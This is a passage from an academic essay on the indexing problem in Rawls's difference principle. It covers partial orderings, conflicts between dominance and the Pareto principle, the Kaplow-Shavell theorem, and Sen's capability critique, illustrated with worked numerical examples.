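A Rawlsian should therefore reject the assumption that only the pattern matters. Rawls's remark that his principle needs only ordinal judgements does not commit him to this assumption, because the remark concerns the finished index. We can rank whole bundles as better or worse and still take account of how much income each contains, just as a shopper can choose between two baskets of groceries by considering how much of each item they contain.

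Income comes in amounts, but the powers of office have no obvious unit. An official might know only that a supervisor has more authority than a labourer and a director more than a supervisor. If the index can use the amounts of income but only the order of the powers, a milder form of the problem remains. If one increase in authority makes up for earning 6 instead of 10, every other increase must too, however small.

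This problem can be avoided by describing the powers in detail instead of grading them. People can decide, without a unit of authority, whether it is better to earn 10 with no say at work or 6 with a vote on hours, safety and dismissals. An index built from such judgements satisfies the proof's other assumptions and doesn't need to give any good absolute priority over the others. The proof rules out only a formula that works from the ranking of each good alone, without anyone's judgement about combinations of goods. Rawls never claimed to have such a formula, and he openly relied on intuitive estimates.

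### Gibbard's principle without an index

Gibbard, whose criticism had first led Rawls to the idea of primary goods, proposed dropping the index. In *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle*, Gibbard (1979) writes that the index gives the principle its content and that Rawls "gives no adequate directions for constructing it". His own version of the principle compares people's prospects for opportunities with a *partial ordering*, which ranks some pairs of prospects and leaves others unranked.

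The simplest partial ordering of primary goods ranks one position above another only if it has at least as much of every good and more of one. Add a group of cleaners to the example, with an income of 5 and powers of 1. They have less of both goods than either the miners or the clerks, so they are lowest with any positive weights. The difference principle then clearly favors the cleaners, and nobody has to decide how much income a given amount of power is worth. But this ordering does not rank the miners against the clerks. If those were the only two groups, both would count as lowest because neither would rank below the other, and the ordering would not settle which of the two pay rises to choose.

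Comparing opportunities can settle some of these cases. Fleurbaey ranks one set of options at least as high as another if, for each option in the second set, the first contains one with at least as much of every good. Suppose the miners could also take office jobs with an income of 7 and powers of 5, while the clerks can only keep their present jobs. The miners' opportunities then rank higher. A miner who cares about money can stay in the mine, and one who cares about authority can take an office job with as much authority as a clerk has and better pay.

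This comparison holds whatever weight a person gives to powers, so it does not require choosing one. It also suits Rawls's concern with what people can expect over a lifetime, since their present jobs may be a poor guide to that. But if the miners have no access to office work, comparing their opportunities with the clerks' is as hard as comparing their present holdings.

Citizens can extend a partial ordering by agreeing on a range of weights. Sen calls this the "intersection approach", because it accepts only the rankings that hold under all the reasonable weights. If citizens agree that powers deserve a weight between 1.5 and 3, the miners are worse off than the clerks at every weight in the range. If they can agree only on a range from 1 to 2, the two groups stay unranked.

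According to Fleurbaey, Rawls responded favourably to Sen's suggestion in 1993. He said that we suppose citizens' plans require roughly the same kind of primary goods, and that without such assumptions the index problem is "known to be insoluble". This is a considerable concession, because in 1971 he had said that the difficulties were not as great as they might seem.

Whether an incomplete ranking is good enough depends on what we want from the principle. It may condemn a society whose cleaners could have more of everything without any other group falling below them. It will often fail to say which of two decent economic systems is better, and Rawls hoped his principle would help with such questions. On the other hand, a complete index would give an answer about the miners and the clerks even if the reasons on each side were evenly balanced, and the precision of that answer would be false.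 (Even the judgement that someone with more of every good is better off can conflict with people's own preferences, as Gibbard noticed.)

### How far Rawls's defences reach

Rawls gave three answers to the problem of how to weight the goods. Few goods remain to be weighed once liberty and opportunity have priority, the goods need to be weighted only for the least advantaged group, and legislators can settle the details later.

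Reducing the number of goods makes the task smaller but leaves the same problem, since the proof about patterns needs only two goods. The reduction also depends on the priority of liberty, which has limits. Arrow points out that Rawls rests this priority on what people would prefer, and that Rawls claims only that they would refuse to trade liberty for income once they reach a certain level of wealth. Arrow calls this an empirical judgement. Below that level, liberty may have to be weighed against income, and the index would then need a weight for liberty in the poorest societies.

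Rawls's point about the lowest group works for the cleaners, whom we can identify without weights. But we must still decide what would make them better off, as in the earlier choice between shared control and managers' control. In *The Indexing Problem Part One*, the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff gives an example from disputes over the welfare state. Radical critics have argued that benefits, especially those paid in kind, take social and political power away from the poor. One policy might raise the incomes of the least advantaged but make them dependent on welfare officials, while another might give them more power and less money.

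Suppose the cleaners would have an income of 8 and powers of 1 under the first policy, and an income of 6 and powers of 3 under the second. The policies tie if the index gives powers the same weight as income, and the second is better if it gives powers more weight.

Wolff concludes that Rawls "assumes away any indexing problem at all" by supposing that people with little income also have little power. This is a fair criticism of using income as a stand-in, but Wolff's other example is weaker. He asks how anyone could compare a ten per cent better chance of a medical career with a loss of 5,000 dollars a year. Rawls gives fair equality of opportunity priority over the difference principle, so a gain in income could not justify denying someone a fair chance of that career.

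Wolff also argues that every index needs a moral premise from outside, and that Rawls therefore fails in his stated aim of replacing moral judgements with judgements of rational prudence. This objection applies more to the 1971 book than to the later theory, which openly starts from a moral ideal of the citizen. But that ideal gives little help in deciding how much weight each good should have. Two people can agree that citizens need income to pursue their aims and offices to develop their capacities for self-government, yet disagree about whether the cleaners should prefer the first policy or the second.

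The third defence relies on Rawls's account of how people would apply his principles. The original position is followed by a constitutional convention, then a legislature, and finally the judges and officials who handle particular cases. The veil of ignorance lifts a little at each stage, so legislators know their society's resources and level of economic development. They don't have to weigh every possible combination of goods. If the only practical choice is between the two policies for the cleaners, they need to decide only whether powers deserve a weight above 1.

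This is a reasonable division of labour, and it weakens any theorem that requires every combination of goods to be possible. But it creates a problem in the original position, where the parties are supposed to compare the difference principle with its rivals. They would be choosing a principle whose implications for some central questions depend on weights that nobody has set. They might accept that if all reasonable weights gave similar results, but the example of the miners and the clerks shows that reasonable weights can give different ones.

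Legislators also have interests. Each group gains if the good it has more of receives a low weight, because it then counts as the lowest group. The clerks therefore gain from a low weight on powers, and the miners from a high one. Rawls expects legislators to vote for what they think is just, not for their own advantage. Arrow doubted that this could be enough, because a society needs people to express their own interests in order to find out whether its arrangements are just. If he is right, legislators would need to hear from the miners and the clerks as interested parties when debating the weights, which makes it harder to treat the result as an impartial standard for judging between them.

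Formal work on the difference principle can proceed without settling any of this. Shenoy and Martin (1983), in *Two interpretations of the difference principle in Rawls's theory of justice*, start with a single real number for each position's lifetime share of income, wealth and social position. They show that with two classes, maximin selects the most equal of the efficient distributions, those in which nobody can gain unless someone else loses. This restatement depends on the weights as much as the original does. The miners and the clerks have equal index values at a weight of 4/3, but values of 20 and 31 at a weight of 5.

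Rawls's argument from reciprocity raises the same question. It measures gains against the equal division of income and wealth that Otsuka stresses, and once powers of office are included, it is no longer obvious what counts as a gain. Suppose an equal division would give everyone an income of 5 and powers of 3, and a more productive system would give its workers an income of 7 and powers of 1. The workers have gained if a unit of powers counts for less than a unit of income, and lost if it counts for more. The claim that the better off have not gained at the workers' expense therefore also depends on the weight given to powers.

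## When the index and people's own preferences disagree

Even if citizens agree on the weights, the index can rank two options in the opposite order from the person they affect. Suppose the index adds units of income and units of leisure, which Rawls was willing to count as a primary good. The worst-off person in a society can have either 4 units of income and 9 of leisure, or 9 of income and 5 of leisure. The index is 13 for the first option and 14 for the second. But this person counts leisure double, so the first is worth 22 to them and the second 19. Everyone else has the same goods either way and an index above 14.

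Primary-goods maximin selects (9, 5) because its index is 14, while the index of (4, 9) is 13. But the worst-off person, whom the rule is supposed to benefit, would rather have (4, 9), and nobody prefers (9, 5), so the choice violates the Pareto principle. If (4, 9) came with a little extra income for everyone else, everyone would prefer it, and primary-goods maximin would still select (9, 5).

Doubling the weight of leisure would make the index match this person's preferences, but it would then conflict with other people's. Suppose the index treats a unit of leisure as worth 2 units of income, while someone else in the lowest group thinks it is worth only 1. If he gives up a unit of leisure for 1.5 units of income, he is better off in his own view, but his index falls by half a unit. Whenever a person's rate of exchange differs from the index's, a trade at a rate between the two will make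 him better off by one measure and worse off by the other.

In a footnote to his 1982 essay, Rawls credits Gibbard with showing that the difference principle conflicts with the Pareto principle even when income is the only good it counts. An index of income alone would also select (9, 5), since it ignores leisure.

### Having more of everything

Comparing people only when one has more of every good than the other would avoid disputes about weights, but even this conflicts with respect for people's own preferences. Sen thought such cases were clear without any agreement on weights, and the cleaners in the earlier example seemed certain to be the lowest group because they had less of every good.

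Two conditions conflict. Under *dominance*, a person who has more of every good than someone else is better off than that person. Under the other condition, each person is better off with whichever bundle of goods they prefer. Suppose Ida values income five times as much as leisure, and Jon values leisure five times as much as income.

| Bundle (income, leisure) | Worth to Ida | Worth to Jon |
|---|---|---|
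| *a* = (10, 1) | 51 | 15 |
| *b* = (2, 11) | 21 | 57 |
| *c* = (1, 10) | 15 | 51 |
| *d* = (11, 2) | 57 | 21 |

The two conditions together give four comparisons.

1. Ida with *a* is better off than Ida with *b*, because she prefers *a*.
2. Ida with *b* is better off than Jon with *c*, because *b* contains more of both goods.
3. Jon with *c* is better off than Jon with *d*, because he prefers *c*.
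4. Jon with *d* is better off than Ida with *a*, because *d* contains more of both goods.

The chain implies that Ida with *a* is better off than Ida with *a*, which is impossible. The argument doesn't require comparing Ida's numbers with Jon's or using common weights.

It doesn't depend on such extreme tastes either. It requires only that Ida prefer some bundle *x* to another bundle *y*, while Jon prefers *y* to *x*. Bundle *x*⁻ has a little less of each good than *x*, and *y*⁺ has a little more of each than *y*. If the differences are small enough, Ida will normally still prefer *x*⁻ to *y*⁺. Then Ida with *x*⁻ is better off than Ida with *y*⁺, who is better off than Jon with *y*, who is better off than Jon with *x*, who is better off than Ida with *x*⁻. In the table, *x* is *d* and *y* is *c*.

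Fleurbaey points out that a person can have more of everything than someone else and still have a mix of goods that suits her badly. When Ida holds (2, 11) and Jon holds (1, 10), she has more of both goods, but most of what she has is leisure, which she values little. She would prefer (4, 6), which Jon would consider much worse than his own bundle. It is therefore not obvious that she is better off than Jon.

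The conflict remains when we compare opportunities instead of holdings. If each person can choose any bundle with no more income and no more leisure than the one listed, Ida and Jon will both take the full amounts, so the same four comparisons hold for their sets of options. Fleurbaey considers the defence that a badly composed set does less harm than a badly composed bundle, since it still leaves some choice. He accepts this but asks why people should have no say in what their options contain.

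### Different versions of the dilemma

Economists reached this dilemma in several ways, beginning with Gibbard's 1979 argument. In a 1998 working paper, *The Indexing Impasse*, Brun and Tungodden showed that Sen's intersection approach, which uses a range of reasonable weights, does not reconcile an index of primary goods with the Pareto principle. They published the result in 2004 as *Non-welfaristic theories of justice*.

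Economists who study income inequality usually accept that a transfer from a richer to a poorer person does not make the distribution worse, provided that the richer person stays richer. In *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003) extended this rule to several goods, applying it only when the giver has more of every good than the receiver both before and after the transfer. They proved that the rule conflicts with the Pareto principle whenever two people have different preferences. The distributions below illustrate the proof, with Ida's and Jon's tastes unchanged.

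| Distribution | Ida's goods | Jon's goods | Worth to Ida | Worth to Jon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (11, 1) | (14, 12) | 56 | 74 |
| B | (12, 6) | (13, 7) | 66 | 48 |
| C | (12, 14) | (1, 11) | 74 | 56 |
| D | (7, 13) | (6, 12) | 48 | 66 |

Moving from A to B transfers 1 unit of income and 5 of leisure from Jon, who has more of both, to Ida, so B ranks at least as high as A under the transfer rule. Both people prefer C to B. Moving from C to D transfers 5 units of income and 1 of leisure from Ida, who now has more of both, to Jon, so D ranks at least as high as C. But both people prefer A to D, so the rankings form a circle. The total amounts of income and leisure in A and B differ from those in C and D. If the totals are fixed, such a circle requires at least three people.

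Primary-goods maximin agrees with both transfers whatever the weights. With equal weights, the lowest index is 12 under A and C and 18 under B and D, so the rule ranks B above C and D above A, although both people prefer C to B and A to D. The rule would rank C above B only if leisure had more than 2.2 times the weight of income, and A above D only if leisure had less than about 0.45 times the weight of income. No weight meets both conditions, so primary-goods maximin can't match both unanimous preferences.

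A rule that follows people's preferences when they are unanimous, and the index only when they disagree, ranks these four distributions in a circle. It ranks A above D and C above B because both people agree, and D above C and B above A because of the index. Whichever distribution a government chose, the rule would rank another one higher. Fleurbaey and Trannoy find that giving priority to transfers, with the Pareto principle as the fallback, also produces a circle.

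The transfer rule combines a view about who is better off with a preference for equality, so an opponent might blame the conflict on the preference for equality. Fleurbaey's 2006 paper removes that preference and imposes the conditions directly on comparisons between people, as in the four-step argument about Ida and Jon. It also shows that if dominance applies to all bundles, respect for preferences requires everyone to rank all bundles in the same order. If people may have any ordinary preferences, dominance can apply only within a "thin" set of bundles, where one of any two bundles has at least as much of every good as the other. Bundles that each contain equal amounts of income and leisure form such a set.

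Pattanaik and Xu (2007), in *Minimal relativism, dominance, and standard of living comparisons based on functionings*, don't need the Pareto principle, only "minimal relativism", a minimal respect for differences in how individuals or communities evaluate ways of living. According to Fleurbaey, the conflict with dominance arises if one bundle is better than another for one person and worse for someone else. The conflict therefore affects people who reject the Pareto principle but still think that what makes a life go well can vary from person to person.

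Tungodden and Vallentyne (2013), in *Liberal Resourcism*, allow a ranking to leave many pairs of people uncompared, but the contradiction remains because the two conditions imply the four comparisons that produce it. Their argument also puts no restriction on the goods, which may be primary goods, market goods or capabilities.

### Kaplow and Shavell's theorem

Economists have also argued that the Pareto principle rules out every measure based on more than utility. In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) defend a theorem they published in 2001 under the same title. It concerns methods that give each complete description of society a number, with higher numbers for better societies. According to the theorem, if the number depends on anything besides people's utilities, and the method is continuous in one good, it will sometimes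 rank one state above another even though everybody prefers the second.

Continuity here means a tiny change in how much people have of that good changes the number only slightly. The good must be something everyone wants more of, such as income. The proof has four steps.

1. A method that uses information besides utility must somewhere give different numbers to two states in which each person has the same utility. Call the state with the higher number *S* and the other *T*.
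2. Give everyone in *T* a little more of the good, and call the result *T*⁺.
3. By continuity, if the extra amount is small enough, the number for *T*⁺ is still lower than the number for *S*.
4. Everyone prefers *T*⁺ to *T* and finds *T* exactly as good as *S*, so everyone prefers *T*⁺ to *S*. But the method ranks *S* higher.

The person who counts leisure double finds 12 units of income and 5 of leisure, written (12, 5), as good as (4, 9), since both are worth 22 to them. The index of income plus leisure is 17 for the first bundle and 13 for the second. Suppose everyone else has an index above 17 and the same goods in both states. Now add one unit of income for everybody to the state with (4, 9). The first person then has (5, 9), which is worth 23 to them, and all the others are better off too. Everyone prefers this state to the one with (12, 5), but its lowest index is 14, so primary-goods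 maximin still ranks the state with (12, 5) higher.

A method can escape the theorem by being discontinuous. It might add up utilities and use the index only to break exact ties. A penny more for everyone would then outweigh any difference in the index, so this method never breaks the Pareto principle. But the index would almost never affect the result, and no Rawlsian would want that. The legal scholar Howard Chang, in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (2000), had already objected that "any" is too strong, because the theorem covers only methods that meet continuity and independence conditions. Woo (2018) also calls the continuity assumption problematic, but rebuilds the theorem on a weaker assumption, that a careful evaluation should not magnify small errors.

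According to Kaplow and Shavell, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang accept the theorem in a 2003 comment for a single society whose members' utility functions are fixed. But social choice theorists use "welfarism" for a stronger claim, that the same formula must rank lists of utilities whatever people's utility functions are. A method could depend only on utilities within each society and still use other information to choose the formula for each society. The theorem rules this out only with further assumptions, such as transitivity and independence.

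Kaplow and Shavell agree but reply that the point is irrelevant to their purpose. They were arguing against principles that use information besides utility within one society, such as the principle that punishments should fit crimes. A defender of such a principle would not be satisfied with a society that judged everything by utility and chose only its formula on other grounds.

The theorem applies to Rawls's index because the index distinguishes (12, 5) from (4, 9) when everyone's utility is the same. Among societies that already secure liberty and fair opportunity, primary-goods maximin also meets the continuity assumption, since giving everyone an extra penny raises the lowest index by a penny. The theorem therefore shows that changing the list of goods or their weights could not remove the conflict for such an index. Because the theorem is not an argument for the Pareto principle, a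 reader can take it as a reason to reject the index or as a reason to doubt that unanimous preference should always prevail.

### Measuring goods through each person's preferences

If we drop dominance, we can base a measure on how each person ranks bundles of goods. Fleurbaey gives an example that he traces to Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler's 1978 work. A person's level is the number of reference bundles, each containing, say, one unit of income and one of leisure, that would make them exactly as well off as they are now, in their own view.

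For Ida, *a* is worth 51 and the reference bundle is worth 6, so her level with *a* is 51/6, or 8.5. The table gives each person's level with each of the four bundles.

| | *a* = (10, 1) | *b* = (2, 11) | *c* = (1, 10) | *d* = (11, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 8.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| Jon | 2.5 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 3.5 |

The ranking is no longer circular, because Jon with *c* now ranks above Ida with *b*, even though she has more of both goods. The measure also matches the preferences of the person who counts leisure double. With the same reference bundle, (4, 9) gives a level of 7.3 and (9, 5) a level of 6.3.

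This is still not a measure of satisfaction. If we doubled all of Ida's numbers to show that she enjoys everything twice as much, the reference bundle would also be worth twice as much to her, so her levels would not change. Arrow's claret drinker gains nothing from his dissatisfaction either. If income is the only good, he and the modest eater are at the same level whenever they have the same income.

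Arneson argued in 1990 that Rawls had no room for a measure of this kind. If the index uses the same weights for everyone, it judges some people's situations by an idea of the good life they do not share. If it follows each person's preferences, it seems to turn into a measure of welfare. Fleurbaey replies that this dilemma arises only if we must compare Ida and Jon solely by the utility each gets from his or her present bundle. His measure also considers how they rank other bundles, including multiples of the reference bundle. It falls within the gap that the 2003 comment pointed out, because the formula that turns utilities into levels changes with people's preferences, yet in any one society states with the same utilities have the same levels, so the measure respects the Pareto principle.

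The difficulty with this measure is choosing the reference bundle, because the choice can change who counts as worse off. Suppose Ida and Jon both have (5, 5), which is worth 30 to each. If the reference has equal amounts of the two goods, both are at level 5. If it is 2 units of income and 1 of leisure, it is worth 11 to Ida and 7 to Jon. Her level is then 2.7 and his is 4.3, so she is worse off although their goods are identical. If it is 1 unit of income and 2 of leisure, Jon is worse off. Fleurbaey suggests using principles of fairness to settle such questions. For instance, if people have a right to an equal share of resources, then someone who prefers an equal share to her own bundle has done less well than someone who prefers his own bundle to an equal share. This gives a reason for choosing one reference over another, but people must still argue about the reason, as they had to argue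 about the weights.

A related measure is *equivalent income*, the income that would leave someone as well off as they are now if the other goods were at a reference level. If the reference level of leisure is 6, the person who counts leisure double has an equivalent income of 10 with (4, 9) and 7 with (9, 5). Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2012) find this approach attractive but point out that it assumes people have well-defined preferences, which behavioural economics puts in doubt. If a person's choice between pay and free time depends on how the offer is worded, they may have no definite equivalent income.

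Rawls would also object that citizens could lose or gain a claim on others by changing what they care about, which he wanted to avoid when he made people responsible for their ends. If Ida came to share Jon's tastes, her level with *b* would rise from 3.5 to 9.5 without any change in her goods. Rawls also wanted a measure that citizens can check in public. Tungodden and Vallentyne answer that officials need to know only how a person ranks bundles, which they can infer, with some risk of error, from behaviour such as buying apples instead of oranges at the same price. This is easier than measuring satisfaction but harder than looking up someone's income, because few people face real choices between all the relevant mixtures of income, leisure and authority.

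### Leaving some people unranked

Tungodden and Vallentyne prefer to keep each person's own ranking and make fewer comparisons between people. They also require these comparisons to be sensitive to people's different ideas of a good life, so dominance alone is not enough. Their account is coherent, but they concede that it provides no comparison for a broad range of bundles.

Keeping an index consistent with people's own preferences can leave some comparisons unsettled, as a simple rule shows. The rule counts Ida as better off than Jon only if Jon prefers every bundle she finds as good as her own to what he has. Suppose he has 11 units of income and 2 of leisure, worth 21 to him, and she has 12 units of income and 3 of leisure, worth 63 to her. She would be just as happy with 12.6 units of income and no leisure, but that bundle is worth only 12.6 to Jon, so the rule does not rank her above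 him even though she has more of both goods. If she instead has 20 units of income and 10 of leisure, worth 110 to her, the rule does rank her above him. Of the bundles she finds equally good, the one Jon likes least is 22 units of income and no leisure, and he still prefers it to his own.

The rule leaves fewer pairs unranked when tastes are closer. If Ida valued income only 1.2 times as much as leisure, and Jon leisure only 1.2 times as much as income, she would rank above him with (12, 3). Rawls's assumption that citizens need roughly the same primary goods would help a great deal if it also meant that they want them in roughly the same proportions. If it doesn't, the difference principle may often fail to identify who is worst off, even when one group has less of everything than another.

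### Keeping a common index

Rawls gives up the Pareto principle where it conflicts with the index. In a footnote on Gibbard, he says the conflict is not a serious problem, given the balance of reasons for comparing people by primary goods. He adds that the principle has only a subordinate place in his theory, particularly when it concerns welfare.

His reason is that desires are not in themselves reasons of justice. A preference does not become a claim of justice by being unopposed or strongly held.

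This is a good reply to the claret drinker, who wants something at other people's expense. It is less convincing in the leisure example, where the worst-off person would give up income for free time and nobody else would lose anything. His wish gives him no claim on others, but that does not explain why institutions should overrule it. A Rawlsian can answer that the index is for judging institutions, and that good institutions would let the worst-off person choose his own hours. But this answer works only if both (4, 9) and (9, 5) are available under the same institutions. If each comes with a different economic system, someone has to choose between the systems.

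In some cases, many people would agree with Rawls that a person's preference should not settle how well off they are. Fleurbaey and Trannoy mention the illegal kidney trade in some developing countries, which provides some evidence of how much money the poorest people would accept for a kidney. They doubt that we would want to use this evidence to judge how well off people are. However, desperation makes a person's willingness to sell a kidney suspect, and that reason for doubt does not apply to an ordinary worker's wish for a shorter week.

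As Arneson's dilemma suggests, people with preferences unusual for their position can still complain that the index measures their situation by someone else's priorities. Rawls's account of citizens' needs does not give the person in the example a reason why a unit of leisure should count for no more than a unit of income.

The parties in the original position might therefore want an exception to the index when everyone prefers a distribution it ranks lower. They know that tastes differ, and nobody would lose by the exception in any single case. But the index with this exception is the combined rule that ranked A above D, D above C, C above B and B above A. To rank all four distributions consistently, the parties have to keep the index without the exception or choose a different measure.

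## Sen's objection that people need different amounts of goods

Ida and Jon want different things from the same goods, but people also differ in what they can do with those goods. An income that gives most people a comfortable life may not be enough for someone with a serious disability to leave the house, yet an index of primary goods ranks that person and the others as equally well off. Sen made this objection in his 1979 lecture, using a case that is also a problem for utilitarians.

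### Three verdicts on one case

Sen imagines dividing a fixed income between two people, one of whom has a disability and gets half as much utility as the other from any given income. In the figures below, Mara is the disabled person, Leo is the other, and they share 500 units of income. An income of *y* gives Mara a utility of √*y* and Leo 2√*y*, so for both of them each extra unit adds less utility than the one before.

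| Rule | Mara's income | Leo's income | Mara's utility | Leo's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum of utilities | 100 | 400 | 10 | 40 |
| Utility leximin | 400 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Difference principle, with income as the index | 250 | 250 | 15.8 | 31.6 |

A utilitarian gives income to whoever would gain more from the next unit, and at equal incomes that is Leo. Mara then has less income than Leo and also gets less from any income she has. Utility leximin instead gives Mara more income than Leo, until the two are equally satisfied. The difference principle divides the income equally, because the total is fixed and no inequality could raise the lower share. Mara's disability does not affect the index of primary goods.

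Sen's case requires that Mara be worse off than Leo at equal incomes and also gain less from a little more income. He does not claim that utilitarians must always give disabled people less. If Mara's disability caused her constant pain but she gained as much as Leo from each extra unit of income, an equal division would produce the largest sum of utility. The utilities must also describe how the two people actually fare. A utilitarian could choose a scale on which helping Mara counts for more, but the numbers would then only reflect a moral judgement already made.

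In 1973 Sen argued against utilitarianism with a principle he called the weak equity axiom. As Gilardone (2011) explains in *Rawls' influence and counter-influence on Sen*, the axiom requires that if one person is worse off than another whenever their incomes are equal, that person should not receive less income. The utilitarian division breaks this rule but the equal division does not, so Sen could not use the axiom against the difference principle. Gilardone also finds that until 1979 Sen described Rawls's rule as maximising the welfare of the worst-off person. On that reading, Rawls would give Mara 400. Sen could accuse the difference principle of neglecting her only after he recognised that it measures primary goods.

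If Mara's disability also keeps her out of well-paid work, the difference principle will help her because she is poor. But it will treat her like anyone else with the same income, however much more she needs because of her disability. Rawls wrote in 1975 that hard cases can "distract our moral perception" by making us think of distant people whose fate arouses pity and anxiety. Sen answers that hard cases exist, and that leaving them out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake.

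### The same person, content with her life

Of the three rules, only utility leximin gives Mara more than Leo, and it does so because she is dissatisfied. Sen therefore changes the case so that the disabled person is no longer dissatisfied. She has a jolly disposition, or expects little and is delighted by every rainbow, or believes that her condition is a just penalty for misdeeds in a past life.

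Suppose Mara's cheerfulness adds 15.8 to her utility at every level of income. With 250 units each, she and Leo both have a utility of 31.6, so utility leximin now divides the income equally. Maximizing the sum of utilities still gives her only 100, because being cheerful does not change what she gains from extra income. The difference principle still gives her 250. She finds it as hard to get about as before, and none of the rules gives her extra income for that difficulty.

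Low expectations may result from a disadvantage. Someone who has been shut indoors for years may stop wanting to go out. Philosophers call preferences that have adjusted to what is available *adaptive preferences*. The better a person adapts, the weaker their claim becomes under any rule that tries to raise low utilities. An index of primary goods still shows the loss when people learn to live with few goods, as Ann did under policy C. But it does not show Mara's disadvantage, because she has as many goods as Leo.

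Sen concludes that if we still think Mara has a claim to help, that claim cannot rest on how much satisfaction the help would produce, on her total satisfaction, or on a shortage of primary goods. Combining the three kinds of information would not reveal her disadvantage either. He suggests that they leave out whether a person can do basic things such as move about, meet nutritional needs, get clothing and shelter, and take part in community life. He calls these abilities *basic capabilities*.

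Sen thinks satisfaction is a poor guide to how urgent someone's needs are, but he finds it hard to justify Rawls's view that it has no direct bearing on them. He says people in the original position would presumably care about the joys and sufferings of the lives they might turn out to have.

### What goods do for people

A capability comes between having goods and being satisfied with them. Mara and Leo have the same income and, in the second version of the case, the same satisfaction, but only Leo can cross town. To see this, we have to look at Mara's goods together with her body and surroundings.

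Sen later called the things a person does and the states a person is in *functionings*. A person's *capability* is the range of functionings they could achieve. Someone who fasts may be as undernourished as someone who has no food, but the person who fasts could eat.

Lowry (2018), in *Sen's Capability Critique*, gives the example of a basketball league that charges 60 dollars to join and plays in a building without wheelchair access. A wheelchair user with 60 dollars can't turn the money into a place in the league. Lowry explains this with the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns's three types of *conversion factors*. Personal factors include the player's body and the cost of a wheelchair, environmental factors include the building's design, and social factors include other people's attitudes towards disabled players. A town could respond by paying for medical treatment, altering the building, buying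 sports wheelchairs, or persuading non-disabled players to join a wheelchair league.

Most of these remedies are not payments to the wheelchair user. Mara received four times Leo's income under utility leximin, but that would not put a lift in a public building. Asking what she is able to do can therefore change the kind of help she receives as well as the amount.

Sen says Rawls's approach has an element of "fetishism" because it treats goods as if they were advantage itself. For Sen, advantage is a relationship between people and goods. Utilitarians recognise such a relationship, since they value income for the satisfaction it brings, but he thinks they choose the wrong one. He also points out that Rawls justifies primary goods by what people can do with them, but then measures income instead of what income does for people, and the social bases of self-respect instead of self-respect.

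The charge of fetishism is a little unfair to Rawls's later formula, *g* = *f*(*x*, *p*), which does relate goods to persons. Sen's objection is better stated as an objection to holding *p* constant. Because *p* describes the same standard citizen in every case, Mara's difficulty in getting around cannot affect her index.

Sen extends the objection beyond disability to differences in health, longevity, climate, location, working conditions, temperament, and even body size, which affects how much food and clothing people need. He concludes that judging advantage by primary goods alone "leads to a partially blind morality".

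Some of these differences matter less for Rawls, who compares groups, than for someone comparing individuals. If every income group has the same mix of tall and short people, height will not change which group is lowest. But climate and dangerous work can affect a whole group. Suppose miners and shop workers both earn 20,000, but miners spend 3,000 more on heating and on treating damaged lungs. An income index ranks the two groups equally, although the miners have less left for everything else. Even where needs are evenly spread between groups, comparing averages does not help a member of the lowest group who can't use goods as the others can.

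### The haemophiliac's four thousand dollars

Arrow had raised a similar problem six years earlier, in his 1973 review. He describes a haemophiliac who needs about $4,000 of treatment a year to be roughly as safe from bleeding as other people. If this man and a healthy neighbour both earn $12,000, they rank equally on an index of income, although he has only $8,000 left after paying for treatment.

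Arrow asks whether equal income means equality when some people are in worse health than others. If it does not, he argues, consistency requires Rawls to add health to the list of primary goods. Rawls would then have to say how much wealth makes up for how much ill health. Arrow thinks this would bring back all the difficulties about people's different utility functions that primary goods were supposed to avoid.

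In this case, Rawls could avoid them by subtracting the cost of treatment from the man's income. The treatment has a known price and brings him close to ordinary security, so nobody has to find out how much he minds the risk of bleeding. This method fails when no treatment is available. If no operation would enable Mara to walk, there is no price to subtract, and someone has to judge how much income would make up for not walking. People disagree about that, much as they disagree about the value of leisure.

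Very expensive treatment causes another difficulty. If the haemophiliac's treatment cost $400,000 a year, subtracting it would put him at −$388,000. Maximin would then give him priority over everyone else, however little was left for them. Subtracting treatment costs brings back the special medical needs that Rawls had left out, and so raises a problem close to Arrow's earlier example of ruinously expensive medical procedures.

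### Rawls's replies

In his 1982 essay, Rawls conceded that special medical needs were a difficult problem and put them aside. He assumed that all citizens have physical and psychological capacities within a normal range, because he thought the first problem of justice concerns people who are active and fully cooperating members of society throughout their lives. He suggested that legislators might decide how much to spend on these people's ordinary medical needs, and that this solution might then be extended to harder cases. If no solution could be found even for ordinary needs, he wrote, the idea of primary goods "may have to be abandoned". In a footnote, he suggested that Sen's index of basic capabilities might be useful for special needs and serve as "an essential complement" to primary goods.

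In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls agreed with Sen that basic capabilities are important and that the use of primary goods depends on assumptions about those capabilities. He argued that differences in tastes do not give anyone a claim to more resources, and neither do differences in talent among people who all have the minimum capacities needed for social cooperation. When illness or accident takes people below that minimum, the aim is to restore them through health care. Legislators can decide how much to provide once they know how common the conditions are and what treatment costs.

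In his 2001 restatement, Rawls developed this into a two-part reply. He first argued that primary goods do take account of capabilities, because the list contains what citizens need to develop and use the two moral powers. This explains how Rawls chose the goods, but it does not fully answer Sen, because Mara may have both moral powers and as much income as Leo and still be unable to do many of the things he does.

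Rawls also replied that the index is more flexible than Sen supposed. He again put aside people with disabilities so grave that they can never contribute to social cooperation. Among everyone else, he said, differences in ability do not call for different shares of primary goods. For example, some people are more impartial and perceptive than others and would make better judges. Fair institutions educate everyone and let people compete for such offices, so officials don't have to measure each person's abilities and distribute goods accordingly. Rawls thought it impossible in practice to measure the full range of capabilities scientifically.

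Rawls's answer on medical needs was that his index measures what people can expect over a whole life. Suppose the lowest group has 1,000 members, each with an income of 20,000, and 10 of them need treatment costing 4,000 each. Public treatment costs 40,000, or 40 per member, which leaves everyone with 19,960 in cash and a right to care with an expected cost of 40. Rawls understood income and wealth broadly enough to include this care, so the index is still 20,000 for each member, although those who fall ill receive 4,000 in care and the others receive none.

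Rawls would expand such care until further spending would lower the expectations of the least advantaged. Legislators must also fund schools, pensions, investment and defence, so medical spending can't grow without limit. This gives him an answer to the case of the $400,000 treatment. But legislators can't use the index to find exactly where to stop. It counts care at its cost, so moving another 40 per person from cash to care leaves the total at 20,000, whether or not the care is worth having.

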